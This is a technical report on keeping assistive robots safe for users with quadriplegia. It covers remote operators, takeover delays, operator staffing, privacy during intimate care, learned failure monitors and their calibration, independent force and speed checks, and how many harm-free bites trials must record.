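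If the user has only an alarm to call a caregiver, nobody may come for a long time, so the arm should stay where it cannot touch the user unless a remote operator supervises it instead. A robot that only fetches objects can still block a doorway or knock over a glass, but the user can usually wait for help with either.

The deployer can time caregivers as well as users. A helper triggers the alarm unannounced while the caregiver is in the shower or running the vacuum cleaner, and records how long the caregiver takes to reach the stop. The deployer uses the slowest time to determine which arrangement applies. Each new caregiver needs a separate test.

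## Relying on a remote operator

A remote operator could cover some of the hours when no caregiver is at home. The operator watches through the robot's cameras, talks to the user and can steer the arm, perhaps from another country. However, an operator on call needs time to connect and understand the scene, and cannot reach in to straighten a fork or clear the user's airway.

### From the call to the handback

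Driverless cars already use remote operators. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) derives the usual sequence of steps in a remote intervention from interviews with experts. The car recognises a problem, alerts an operator and starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which typically ends in a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the scene and, once the car is in a safe state, takes over by either driving the car or advising its software. The operator then hands control back, watches for a while and disconnects.

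An assistive robot could follow the same sequence, and the user could also call the operator. The robot would need to make itself safe before the operator took control, so an arm beside the user's face would have to stop or withdraw while the operator was still connecting.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between a takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) reports that earlier studies recommended allowing 3 to 5 seconds. That recommendation was based on expert drivers who sat in the car and only had to wait for the request. Even after taking control, drivers seem to need more time to see everything relevant.

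An operator may also respond quickly without understanding the situation. One who takes control of a feeding robot and immediately moves it sideways could force the fork against the user's teeth. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews an experiment in which drivers watching a video had 4 to 6 seconds to take over before reaching fog. The extra time made no significant difference, which suggests that they reacted at once without assessing the scene. In another study, people generally preferred to get an explanation 30 seconds before the critical moment and the takeover request 15 seconds before it.

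Remote operators have a harder job than drivers. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that they have to perceive what is in the scene, understand it and predict what happens next through cameras and with a delay. It cites research in which remote observers did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects on video. In a bedroom, an operator might not be able to tell whether a pale shape beside the user's mouth is a napkin or a breathing tube.

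The signal itself travels quickly. In *Advice, not control*, the robotaxi company Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The table combines these figures with those from the driving studies. No study has timed the whole sequence for a robot touching a person with quadriplegia, so the table's times are a starting point for deployers.

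| Step | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or user calls | Under a second to 30 seconds or more | The robot's fault detector or the user's input device |
| An operator becomes free | None to several minutes | Staffing |
| Operator makes a first input | 3–5 seconds | Expert drivers waiting in the car |
| Operator understands the scene | Perhaps 15 seconds or more | The notice that drivers preferred |
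| Picture arrives and command returns | 0.3 seconds, or 0.5 from abroad | Waymo's medians, doubled |
| Operator steers the arm clear | Seconds to minutes | The task and the controls |
| Operator hands back | A few seconds | No urgency if the arm is in a safe state |

Suppose a fork drifts towards a user's cheek at 10 cm per second. An operator who is already watching and reacts in one second stops it after 1.3 seconds, or 13 cm. An operator who needs 5 seconds to take over would stop it after 53 cm, by which time it has hit the user. If the operator is abroad, transmission alone takes long enough for the fork to travel the 5 cm allowed in the earlier time budget. The transmission delays are medians, so half of all messages take longer.

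### Booking help with the laundry

NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, is the best-known consumer product with a remote operator. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, it works autonomously by default, but the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it through a chore it does not know. This service, called Expert Mode, gets the chore done and helps NEO learn. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, so a relative could act as the operator.

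It is unclear how much NEO can do without this help. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched it load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table and fold a sweater, but an operator in a headset controlled the robot for all three tasks, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. As of May 2026, 1X had not specified which functions would work without people, according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*.

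Buyers have also had to wait. 1X opened orders in October 2025 and booked 10,000 robots in five days. In April 2026, 1X told customers in *NEO Factory* (2026) that some would get a robot that year and others later, while employees had priority for the first units. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and noted that the chief executive had promised to put robots in homes before the end of the year.

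NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Customers pay a $200 deposit to join a waiting list. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), 1X promises no date for an invitation to buy and caps its liability at the deposit. Separate terms of sale will govern the robot itself, and a deployer should read them for any commitment about how fast an operator responds.

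Expert Mode is a sensible way to get laundry folded, but it isn't a safety fallback, because an Expert booked for Tuesday morning cannot help when the robot's hand is resting on a user's numb forearm on Monday night. 1X also doesn't present NEO as a care robot yet. Helping people with disabilities is an eventual goal that the company is still refining, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

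Компьютерра reports that an operator can connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time. This protects an owner who can pick up a phone and tap a button, but a user with quadriplegia may be unable to approve a session because the phone is out of reach or the robot's arm is blocking the screen. If a relative holds the account, they could approve a session the user does not want.

The user could instead give limited permission in advance. For example, an operator could connect without asking whenever the user presses a call switch or the robot reports a fault, but only to speak to the user, stop the arm or move it away. For anything else, including finishing the task, the operator would need new approval from the user, who could give it by blinking.

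### One operator, many robots

Remote supervision saves labour only if operators divide their time among several robots. Suppose one operator covers ten robots, each of which needs help 5% of the time, independently of the rest. When one user's robot calls, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37.

More than one call in three may therefore come while the operator is busy. If helping a robot takes two minutes, a user who calls during that time waits about a minute on average, and longer if others are already waiting.

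Pooling operators helps a great deal if there are enough of them. If ten operators share 100 robots, a caller waits only when at least ten of the other 99 robots need help at once. The table shows the chance that every operator is busy. The last column assumes that each robot needs help 15% of the time, as might happen at dinner.

| Operators | Robots | All busy if robots need help 5% of the time | All busy if robots need help 15% of the time |
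|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 37% | 77% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 80% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 88% |
| 10 | 100 | 3% | 94% |

At 15%, every ten robots need one and a half operators on average. Pooling then makes matters worse, because a large overloaded pool hardly ever has a free operator. The 5% column is also optimistic if that figure covers only the time operators spend helping, since unanswered calls pile up. Robots also do not fail independently, and a faulty software update could make all 100 call in the same minute.

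Operators in existing fleets each cover far more than ten robots. Waymo had about 70 operators on duty in February 2026 for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one operator for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles but have relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress. In Japan, robots that restock drinks in convenience stores fail in about 4% of cases, and Robohorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) reports that one operator in Manila can monitor up to 50 robots.

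These ratios work because the machines can usually wait. A dropped can stays on the floor, and a car can often stop safely. The ratios are poor evidence for a robot with a spoon in someone's mouth. In the study by Hoque and colleagues, simulated robots spent time idle even with three robots per person. It is also hard to judge how much human help the car fleets need, since none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often operators step in.

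A feeding service could require the operator, like a caregiver in the room, to confirm before each approach that they are watching. If no operator was free, the wait would be harmless because nothing would be near the user's face. If the operator can stop the arm within 1.3 seconds, the fork could cover the last 30 cm in about eight seconds and stay within the 5 cm allowance. Thirty bites would take about four minutes of undivided attention, spread over a meal of perhaps 45 minutes. The operator could serve other users between bites, but would have to reassess the person and room after each switch.

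### Steering without touch

A caregiver holding a spoon can feel it touch a tooth, but a remote operator usually has to infer this from a camera image. The spoon or the robot's hand may block the view. The robot may have better information than the operator. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control. Sacra's *1X Technologies* describes operators using haptic gloves, which can convey touch, to demonstrate tasks to the company's robots.

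Even perfect touch feedback would arrive late. Suppose an operator presses a washcloth against a cheek at 1 cm per second while the user's head is in a headrest. The hand advances another 3 mm during a 0.3-second round trip. At the industrial table's stiffness for the face, 75 N/mm, the force would rise by 225 N if only the tissue compressed, which is more than three times the industrial limit of 65 N. The cloth and the arm would absorb some of the movement, but the robot still has to enforce its force threshold locally, whatever the operator commands.

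The robot's speed needs a local limit for the same reason. 1X lists a top speed of 8 metres per second for NEO's hands, at which a hand would travel 2.4 metres in 0.3 seconds. A tracking error in the headset might cause such a movement beside a person, even though no operator would intend it.

Where possible, the operator should advise the robot instead of steering it. They might choose "withdraw and try again" or mark the correct piece of food, and the robot would carry out the movement within its own limits. Waymo's operators similarly offer advice that the car's software can reject. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. To test whether a robot ignores dangerous advice, a deployer should have an operator deliberately send it bad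 commands while a mannequin sits in the user's place.

### When the connection drops

The robot should treat the operator's commands as a heartbeat and stop its arm if they cease to arrive. It then has to reach a safe state by itself, because the operator can no longer help. The software for this should run on the robot, as NEO's safety-critical computing does in 1X's design, because software in a distant data centre would fail along with the connection.

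A partly failed connection can be more dangerous than a lost one. If the video freezes, the operator may see a motionless fork and assume that the arm has stopped. The software should time-stamp every image, and blank the screen and halt the arm when the images get too old. It should also discard outdated commands, as after a stop, because several seconds of them could arrive at once.

As with ADA's watchdog, a short cut-off may interrupt the meal, while a long one lets the arm travel further. At ADA's approach speed, the arm travels 20 cm in two seconds. Driverless-car companies have each set their own limits on delay, according to Senator Markey's office, so there is no common figure to adopt. A deployer can log the delay in the user's bedroom and kitchen for a week, including evenings when the household is streaming films, and base the robot's speed on the longer delays instead of the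 median.

The call for help can also fail, and a user who presses a switch and hears nothing cannot tell whether an operator is coming. The robot should check the connection before each approach, confirm aloud that a call has gone through, and alert a local caregiver by another route if the call fails. NEO has both Wi-Fi and 5G, so it could stay connected if the home router fails, but neither would help if the operators' building lost power.

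### Being watched during intimate care

Most people who do not want to be on camera can leave the room or cover the lens. A user with quadriplegia may be unable to do either, even when they are undressed in bed with the robot beside them. They may also need the operator for their safety, which makes it hard to refuse the camera.

1X's privacy measures are poorly suited to an owner who cannot physically intervene. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can set no-go zones, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, which the robot may not enter under remote control. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, describes them as places where the robot will never go. If someone who spends much of the day in bed made the bedroom a no-go zone, they would have no robot there under Oitzman's description, while under Ynetnews' the robot could work there but no operator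 could take over if it needed help.

1X also promises to blur people's faces. That protects the privacy of a guest in the background, but an operator feeding the user needs to see their mouth, and a grimace may be the only sign that something hurts. During a bath, blurring the face would leave the rest of the body in view. A ring of light on NEO's head shows when a session is active, but a user lying on their side may not be able to see it.

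Before the first session, the user therefore needs to decide which tasks an operator may watch, which operators may watch them, and whether anyone may keep the recordings. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, wants companies to protect operators' anonymity, but for intimate care the user has a stronger claim to know who is watching. A small, named team would also learn what the user's gestures mean. Some users would prefer a relative as the operator, while others would much rather have a stranger bathe them.

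Users should be able to accept a remote operator's help without also agreeing to let the company train its robots on their data. The chief executive of 1X has said that the company cannot improve its product without customers' data, and its first buyers have to accept that employees may see them and their homes. Someone who needs a robot to wash them is less free to refuse those terms than someone who wants help folding shirts.

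The user also needs a way to stop the operator from watching at any moment, using a signal they can make during the task. The robot should move its arm away first, because cutting the video while the arm is still on the user's body would protect their privacy but make them less safe. It should then close a physical shutter over the camera and say that it has done so.

### Where a remote operator is enough

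Remote operators suit tasks in which the robot can stop and wait without touching anyone. An operator can guide the robot through laundry, have it bring a drink to a table, free its gripper when it sticks on a drawer, or use it to find a dropped phone. One operator can cover many such robots. A delay of several minutes makes the user wait but rarely causes harm, as long as the robot has not blocked the only door or left a pan on the stove.

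A remote operator can supervise a robot scratching an itch or wiping the user's face with a soft tool if they watch that one robot throughout the contact. The robot must limit its own force and speed, withdraw when the connection fails, and have a stop control that works without the network. The operator then adds judgement, for instance by noticing that the cloth has slipped over the user's nose.

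A remote operator who sees the user choke can only phone for help, so feeding, bathing and shaving at home need the same safeguards with an operator as without one. Crowe imagines remote workers operating humanoids in eldercare facilities, where nearby staff could respond. In a private home, the deployer has to know who has a key and how quickly they can get there.

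## Having the robot detect its own failures

A caregiver in the next room, or an operator who covers several robots, looks at the arm only when alerted. If the user cannot alert them in time, the robot has to do it. A failure detector, or monitor, is a program that computes a score at every step of a task and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, withdraw or ask for help.

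### Four signals of trouble

The first signal is disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, which HG-DAgger measures as doubt. Training several copies of a very large policy is expensive, so developers can instead sample several actions from one policy or compare its successive plans. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), the policy π0 plans 50 actions, carries out five and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap for 45 actions. A large difference between the plans over those 45 actions suggests trouble.

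The second signal is novelty, which the monitor measures by how far the policy's internal features are from those in earlier runs. But an unfamiliar scene does not necessarily lead to failure, and *EqC* (2026) points out that robots often fail in familiar scenes because an object slips or something blocks the camera. A novelty alarm might therefore go off when a user wears a new jumper but miss a loose fork in the usual kitchen.

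A monitor trained on successful and failed runs can also predict the chance of success directly. *SAFE* (2025) does this from the policy's internal features and compares the result with other signals. The table gives the best average score for each type of signal in simulation, on tasks outside the monitor's training. The score is the chance that a failed run looks worse than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%.

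| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| The policy's uncertainty about its own output | 62% |
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 71% |
| Difference between successive plans | 74% |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures | 74% |
| Learned failure score | 78% |

The differences are modest, and not every method works with every policy. Sampling ten actions made one policy 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, while the learned score added less than a millisecond.

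The fourth signal is a mismatch between the robot's expected and actual sensor readings. Force and sound can reveal a spoon knocking against a tooth when the camera's view is blocked.

### The PR2 feeding monitor

Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, used this fourth signal on a PR2 robot that places food inside the user's mouth. The robot's monitor combines readings from a camera, a microphone, a force sensor, a touch-sensitive fabric sleeve, and sensors for joint position and motor current. If the readings differ greatly from those of normal feeding, for example because of a loud, unexpected sound during a bite, the robot pauses and returns the arm to its starting position with the spoon level. A second program then picks the most likely of 12 common causes.

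The first author ate with the robot on 22 days, and 16 of 444 attempts failed, some because of false alarms. Henry Evans used it at home for three days. Eight other people with motor impairments then tried it in the laboratory, where it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure occurred when someone accidentally pressed the on-screen stop button.

That success rate is evidence of how well the robot fed people, but not of how well the monitor detected failures. Park and colleagues had made the monitor less sensitive for those eight people to avoid false alarms, which they could do because an experimenter stood by with a stop button. A user at home without a supervisor would need the original sensitivity.

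Evans has difficulty chewing and swallowing, so the researchers sat him upright and served only yogurt to reduce the risk of aspiration, in which food enters the airway. They suggest that robots for users who cannot clear their own airway may need an alarm to alert nearby caregivers.

### A monitor for large learned policies

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present a recent monitor called VLA-TuG. Each time the policy plans, the monitor works as follows:

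1. It averages the policy's internal features separately for the scene camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and joins the results into a list of 6,144 numbers.
2. A small network with a memory of earlier steps turns the list into a failure score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and estimates which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp.

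In training, every step of a failed run up to the mistake counts as failing, and the program ignores the steps after it. The network therefore learns what precedes a mistake rather than its aftermath. Google's Gemini model identified the time of each mistake from video.

To calibrate the monitor's threshold, the developer sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must catch in time. A program tries many thresholds on a separate set of runs. It accepts a threshold only if a monitor that violated either limit would be very unlikely to do as well. With at least 90% confidence, every accepted threshold then meets both limits on similar runs. If no threshold passes, the program reports that it cannot meet the limits. Earlier methods typically controlled only false alarms.

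Podolinsky and colleagues repeated this in simulation with 14 splits of the data. The table gives averages over the splits in which a threshold passed.

| Limits requested | Divisions that passed | Familiar tasks: false alarms / caught in time | New tasks: false alarms / caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% false alarms | 0 | None | None |
| At most 15%; at least 15% caught | 7 | 5.3% / 39.2% | 9.8% / 27.1% |
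| At most 20%; at least 35% caught | 7 | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% |
| At most 30%; at least 45% caught | 7 | 15.2% / 68.2% | 24.5% / 50.6% |
| At most 50%; at least 65% caught | 10 | 31.1% / 84.5% | 59.2% / 77.6% |

The results on a real Kinova arm were weaker. On a scale where a perfect monitor scores 100, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new ones. Raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score about 20. The arm also had too few successful runs to certify any useful pair of limits.

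An alarm is "in time" if it comes no later than the mistake, so an alarm one step ahead counts as much as one five seconds ahead. The score updates every 0.12 seconds on the real arm and every 0.4 seconds in the main simulation, so a fork moving at 10 cm per second would travel 1.2 cm or 4 cm between updates.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether alarms leave time for the robot to recover. They returned simulated robots to saved moments in failed runs, then either let the policy continue or made the arm release, retreat and try again. For one policy, 32 of 66 failures had no saved moment from which either response was likely to work. Where retreating could work, the last saved moment at which it could do so came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that checked for lack of progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

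*PREFAIL* (2026) counts an alarm after the last useful moment as an error, which is a better test for a feeding robot. But it treats an alarm at exactly that moment as ideal, because this lets the robot finish more of its work. Someone who needs several seconds to respond would want the alarm earlier.

### Calibrating without takeovers

HG-DAgger sets its threshold by averaging the doubt recorded when a human took over. If the user cannot take over, there are no values to average, and if the user can only send a late stop, the average is too high. Suppose doubt is 0.20 on the correct path and rises by 0.10 per second as the fork drifts. A supervisor who reacts in half a second produces a threshold of 0.25, while a user who needs four seconds produces one of 0.60. The monitor would then trigger only after four seconds of drift, reproducing the delay it should remove. The average would also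 omit any drifts that the user could not signal at all.

Newer methods are still partly circular. Cai and colleagues train a program to request help, starting from human takeovers. When a run has no single obvious mistake, Podolinsky and colleagues date the failure to the moment when a human operator would take over. That hypothetical operator can reach the controls and may tolerate a fork near someone's face for longer than the person in the headrest would.

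Conformal prediction avoids takeovers by setting the threshold from successful runs. In its simplest form, the developer records the highest failure score in each of *n* successful runs, sorts these scores from low to high, and uses the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new successful run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of causing an alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calibrates on normal runs alone, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold change over the course of a task. The user can identify the successful runs without acting quickly. Park and colleagues let users mark each attempt as a success or failure afterwards, and used the answers to train and test their monitor.

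The false-alarm guarantee does not cover missed failures, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that it applies only to successful runs under the calibration conditions. A new wheelchair or a different lamp could invalidate it. In simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a monitor tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate had a 26.5% rate on held-out tasks.

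To limit missed failures as well, the developer needs examples of failure. Under VLA-TuG's settings, the developer would have to test a monitor on 57 failures, and the monitor would have to catch every one in time, to show that it catches at least 90% of failures in time. At 75 bites a day, a robot that misdirects the fork once in 1,000 approaches would take about two years to produce that many failures. The developer therefore has to stage failures with a mannequin or volunteers.

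Able-bodied volunteers can stage failures such as a dropped spoon or a disconnected sensor, but their reactions are a poor guide to a user's discomfort. They can lean towards a badly placed spoon and take the bite normally, so the monitor may learn to accept an approach that would press on the lip of someone who cannot lean. The monitor could also raise constant alarms over a user's harmless tremor if no volunteer had one.

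Able-bodied volunteers can push the arm away, which may make it easier for them to tolerate having it close. The nine able-bodied students who tried the PR2 were also very familiar with robots. One participant with motor impairments felt threatened when the thick arm first approached, and another found a robot bigger than herself intimidating. Yet people with motor impairments were generally satisfied with the robot's speed, while the students were neutral, so able-bodied volunteers can either overestimate or underestimate how comfortable users with motor impairments will be.

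A developer can calibrate first on volunteers and then on the user's own meals, with a supervisor present and the arm moving slowly. The user should be able to mark a bite as uncomfortable even if the robot delivered the food, and the developer should not count those bites as successful runs. At 75 bites a day, collecting 99 successful ones takes only a few days.

### Missed failures and needless stops

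A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but interrupts more meals. Suppose a feeding monitor performed as well on each approach as VLA-TuG did on familiar simulated tasks. In the earlier example of 25-bite meals with one misdirected approach in 1,000, the robot misdirects about 27 approaches a year.

| False alarms / caught in time | Needless stops per meal | Failures missed or caught late per year | Needless stops per failure caught |
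|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% / 39.2% | 1.3 | 17 | 135 |
| 10.4% / 58.1% | 2.6 | 11 | 180 |
| 15.2% / 68.2% | 3.8 | 9 | 220 |
| 31.1% / 84.5% | 7.8 | 4 | 370 |

If each needless stop lasts ten seconds, the user waits about 23 minutes at the first setting for every failure the robot catches. Moving from the third setting to the fourth adds 2.7 hours of waiting for each additional failure caught. That is far too long to wait to prevent a dropped piece of broccoli, but well worth it to prevent an eye injury. The developer should therefore use a sensitive threshold near the face and a less sensitive one at the plate.

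Eight interruptions in a 25-bite meal might still lead the user to switch off the monitor. A milder response to moderately high scores would help here too. Halving the fork's speed over the last 30 cm would add three seconds per false alarm, or about 23 seconds per meal at the most sensitive setting. The monitor could reserve the full stop for higher scores.

As with the wouse, nearly all alarms would be false because failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate the minimum share of alarms that are real as

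*p*β / (*p*β + (1 − *p*)α),

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, β the guaranteed share caught in time and α the false-alarm limit. With β = 35% and α = 20%, the result is 71% in their data, where about 58% of runs failed. For the feeding robot, with *p* = 0.1%, it is 0.2%. A caregiver who had to come running for every alarm would soon stop coming, so the robot should first pause and ask the user, and call for help only if the user confirms the problem or does not answer.

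Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues provide a case against acting on alarms at all. They compared the time saved by abandoning failed runs early with the time lost by restarting good ones. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time overall only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. For the lack-of-progress monitor, the limit on one policy was 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Their calculation suits a block-sorting robot, because every failure was a timeout and nobody could get hurt. For a feeding robot, the calculation has to include injuries, and a pause takes much less time than a restart.

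### Errors the monitor shares with the policy

The networks in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. If every demonstration shows the user's mouth in the centre of the headrest, all the networks may steer towards the centre after the user has turned, and the fork would approach a cheek while the estimated uncertainty stayed low. The missed hazard in Cai and colleagues' simulated drive was an error of this kind.

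A monitor that reads the policy's internal features can repeat the policy's mistakes. If glare makes a cheek look like a mouth to the policy, a monitor such as VLA-TuG receives the same distorted features. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes its failure predictor as independent, but the predictor uses the policy's own estimates of its progress and of which relationships between objects matter.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) makes such features easier to interpret. Its monitor can distinguish a gripper that closed too early from one that aimed at the wrong place, which would help a remote operator choose a remedy. On one policy, it separated failed from successful runs with a score of 99.1% and half the false alarms of a monitor using the raw features. But scores like this can overstate how well a monitor detects failures.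 In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, counting steps alone separated failed from successful runs perfectly, because failed runs always lasted until the time limit.

Most of these monitors also learn to predict whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. If the robot delivers the food but bruises the user's lip, the run counts as a success. A monitor without sensors along the robot's arm may not detect the robot's elbow pressing on the user's numb forearm, and silent aspiration may not show up in force readings.

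Pagliarani and colleagues suggest predicting the safety margin itself, such as how far the contact force will stay below its limit. The robot would act only if a cautious estimate of the lowest margin was positive, and otherwise use a fallback. The margin is a better prediction target for a feeding robot, but the developer still has to set the right limit and check the estimates against measured forces.

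### Keeping a simple check on force and speed

A force threshold like ADA's does not depend on the camera, the policy or the training data, so it can work even when errors in all three make the monitor wrong. A technician can test it by pressing a gauge against the fork. A speed check is similarly simple. It uses readings from the joints to stop the arm if the arm moves too fast for its distance from the face.

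Suppose the monitor misses nine misdirected approaches a year, and the force check fails once in 100 contacts, independently of the monitor. Both would then fail on the same approach about once in 11 years. The force check cannot replace the monitor, because it acts only after the fork has touched the user. The force check needs its own sensor and a direct way to stop the arm, since a fault shared with the monitor could disable both. The monitor may lower the force or speed limit when its score rises, but it should never raise either limit.

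A timer is another useful check. In one simulated test by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, stopping every unfinished run at step 168 wasted much less time than following the lack-of-progress monitor. A developer should compare any learned monitor with a timer before relying on it.

Pagliarani and colleagues note that active safety systems can fail when they lose sight of the person, mispredict the person's movement or receive feedback too late. A light, yielding arm reduces the harm in these cases. Park and colleagues used weak joint control so that the PR2's arms would give way in a collision. Springs in the arms also help keep them from dropping quickly if the power fails.

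## Deciding whether the robot may run without a human who can take over

Monitors, force checks and yielding arms all lower the risk to the user, but an assessor still has to decide whether they lower it enough for the robot to run when nobody can take over. Trials with real users are the obvious evidence, but somebody could nearly always take over in the trials so far, so the assessor has to separate the robot's performance from the helpers'.

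### Finding the humans in the trial

Helpers rarely appear in a paper's headline results. HG-DAgger's safety driver is mentioned in the description of the test car, and other helpers in footnotes and safety appendices. The ADA researchers watched the software, moved plates and straightened forks, but they also prepared for meals. Nanavati and colleagues describe how, before Ko's meals at home, one researcher set up the robot and picked up test bites while another cut the food. They then placed the stop button near him. A household would have to do all of this preparation, even though it doesn't count as an intervention.

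A participant's ability to move away can also be a hidden safeguard. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021) had a robot feed carrots to six people, all non-disabled, partly because of safety concerns about including disabled participants. Each had a stop button in their hands or beside them, a researcher sat at the table, and anyone could decline a bite. The instructions were to sit still, but some participants instinctively moved back when the fork approached from above, close to the face. Participants rated the robot's safety 4 out of 5 on average. Someone with their head in a headrest would have stayed in the fork's path. Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to people with limited upper-body movement.

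### Reporting results with and without help

A success rate that includes human help measures the robot and its helpers together. In the first ADA study, all six people ate a meal, but researchers intervened 24 times, at least once in every meal. The same data therefore support three very different figures:

- With help, six out of six people ate a meal.
- At least 113 of the 137 bites eaten (82%) involved no researcher at the time.
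- No meal went by without a researcher's help.

The middle figure overstates the robot's performance, because straightening the fork at the fifth bite also helps with the sixth. The last figure may understate it, since the user might have managed without some of the help. A developer should report the first and last figures together, with a log of what each helper did and what would probably have happened without that help.

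Injuries need stricter treatment than harmless failures. If a helper stops an arm that is swinging towards someone, nobody can know whether it would have hit them, so the developer should count the event as a possible injury. Helpers can let harmless failures, such as dropping a piece of food, run their course to see how the robot copes alone.

### What harm-free bites can prove

Suppose each bite has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of *n* harm-free bites in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

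*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of the 137 bites in the first ADA study caused harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 2.2% per bite. At that rate, a user who eats 30 bites at each of three daily meals would have about two harmful bites a day. The robot is probably much safer than this, but 137 bites are too few to confirm it.

To show that harm occurs less than once in a given period, a developer needs three such periods without harm. A user who takes 90 bites a day takes 32,850 a year, so showing a rate below one harm a year requires 98,550 harm-free bites. At the pace of the first ADA study, those bites would take about 3,600 hours of meals. Twenty users could take that many bites in 55 days, but if one bite caused harm, the requirement would rise to about 156,000 bites.

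Even these figures assume that bites are independent and that the robot stays the same, which is not true of most trials. Bites by the same person are not independent, because that person's posture or tremor affects all of them. Treating the ADA study as six people with one harm-free meal each gives an upper bound of 39% of users harmed per meal. The researchers also made the robot 66% faster after the first participant, so only 122 bites tested the faster version. Retraining a policy creates the same problem, because bites taken with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

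Two of the ADA events were the large, unnecessary arm swings that Ko and a researcher cut short. If both would otherwise have caused harm, the upper bound rises to 4.5%, or about four harmful bites a day.

### Evidence that needs fewer bites

Few developers can collect 100,000 bites for every version, so most have to combine smaller tests with a hazard analysis. The developer lists each harm, such as a fork striking an eye, and everything that could cause it, including glare on the camera, a turned head or a leftover command after a pause. Each cause needs a safeguard that has been tested. If the only safeguard against a serious injury is a person who takes over, the robot is not ready to run without that person, however high its success rate.

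Hard limits on position, speed and force make the testing manageable because a developer can test them separately from the policy. Suppose the policy makes 3,000 approaches to a mannequin without misdirecting the fork, which gives an upper bound of one misdirection in 1,000 approaches. The developer then deliberately misdirects the fork 300 times, and the limits stop it safely every time, so their failure rate is bounded at one in 100. If the two failures are independent, at most one approach in 100,000 is harmful, or about one every three years for this user. This takes 3,300 trials, whereas showing the same rate directly would take about 300,000 harm-free approaches. However, confidence in both bounds together may be as low as 90%. The calculation is invalid if one fault can cause both failures, for example if the policy and the position limit use the same camera.

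Simulation can rule out bad policies with little effort, but a simulator may also contain hidden help. For example, it might give a policy the simulated person's exact joint angles, which no robot has at a bedside. The bathing benchmark by He and colleagues withheld such data. Their most successful method exceeded the force limit in 36 of 140 runs, which is a good reason to keep it away from people. A pass would have been weaker evidence that the method was safe, because the simulated person moves when pushed but does not cough or have spasms, and the upper arm's softness is copied from the forearm's. A robot that passes in simulation should next be tested on a mannequin.

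Near misses, events that could have caused an injury but did not, accumulate faster than injuries. At a rate of two arm swings in 137 bites, a user who takes 90 bites a day would experience more than one swing a day. After fixing the cause, a developer could show that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000 by recording 3,000 bites without a swing, which would take one user about a month. Nobody knows how many swings occur for each injury, so developers can use near misses to tell whether a robot is improving but not to predict how often it will hurt someone.

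### What the law requires of an overseer

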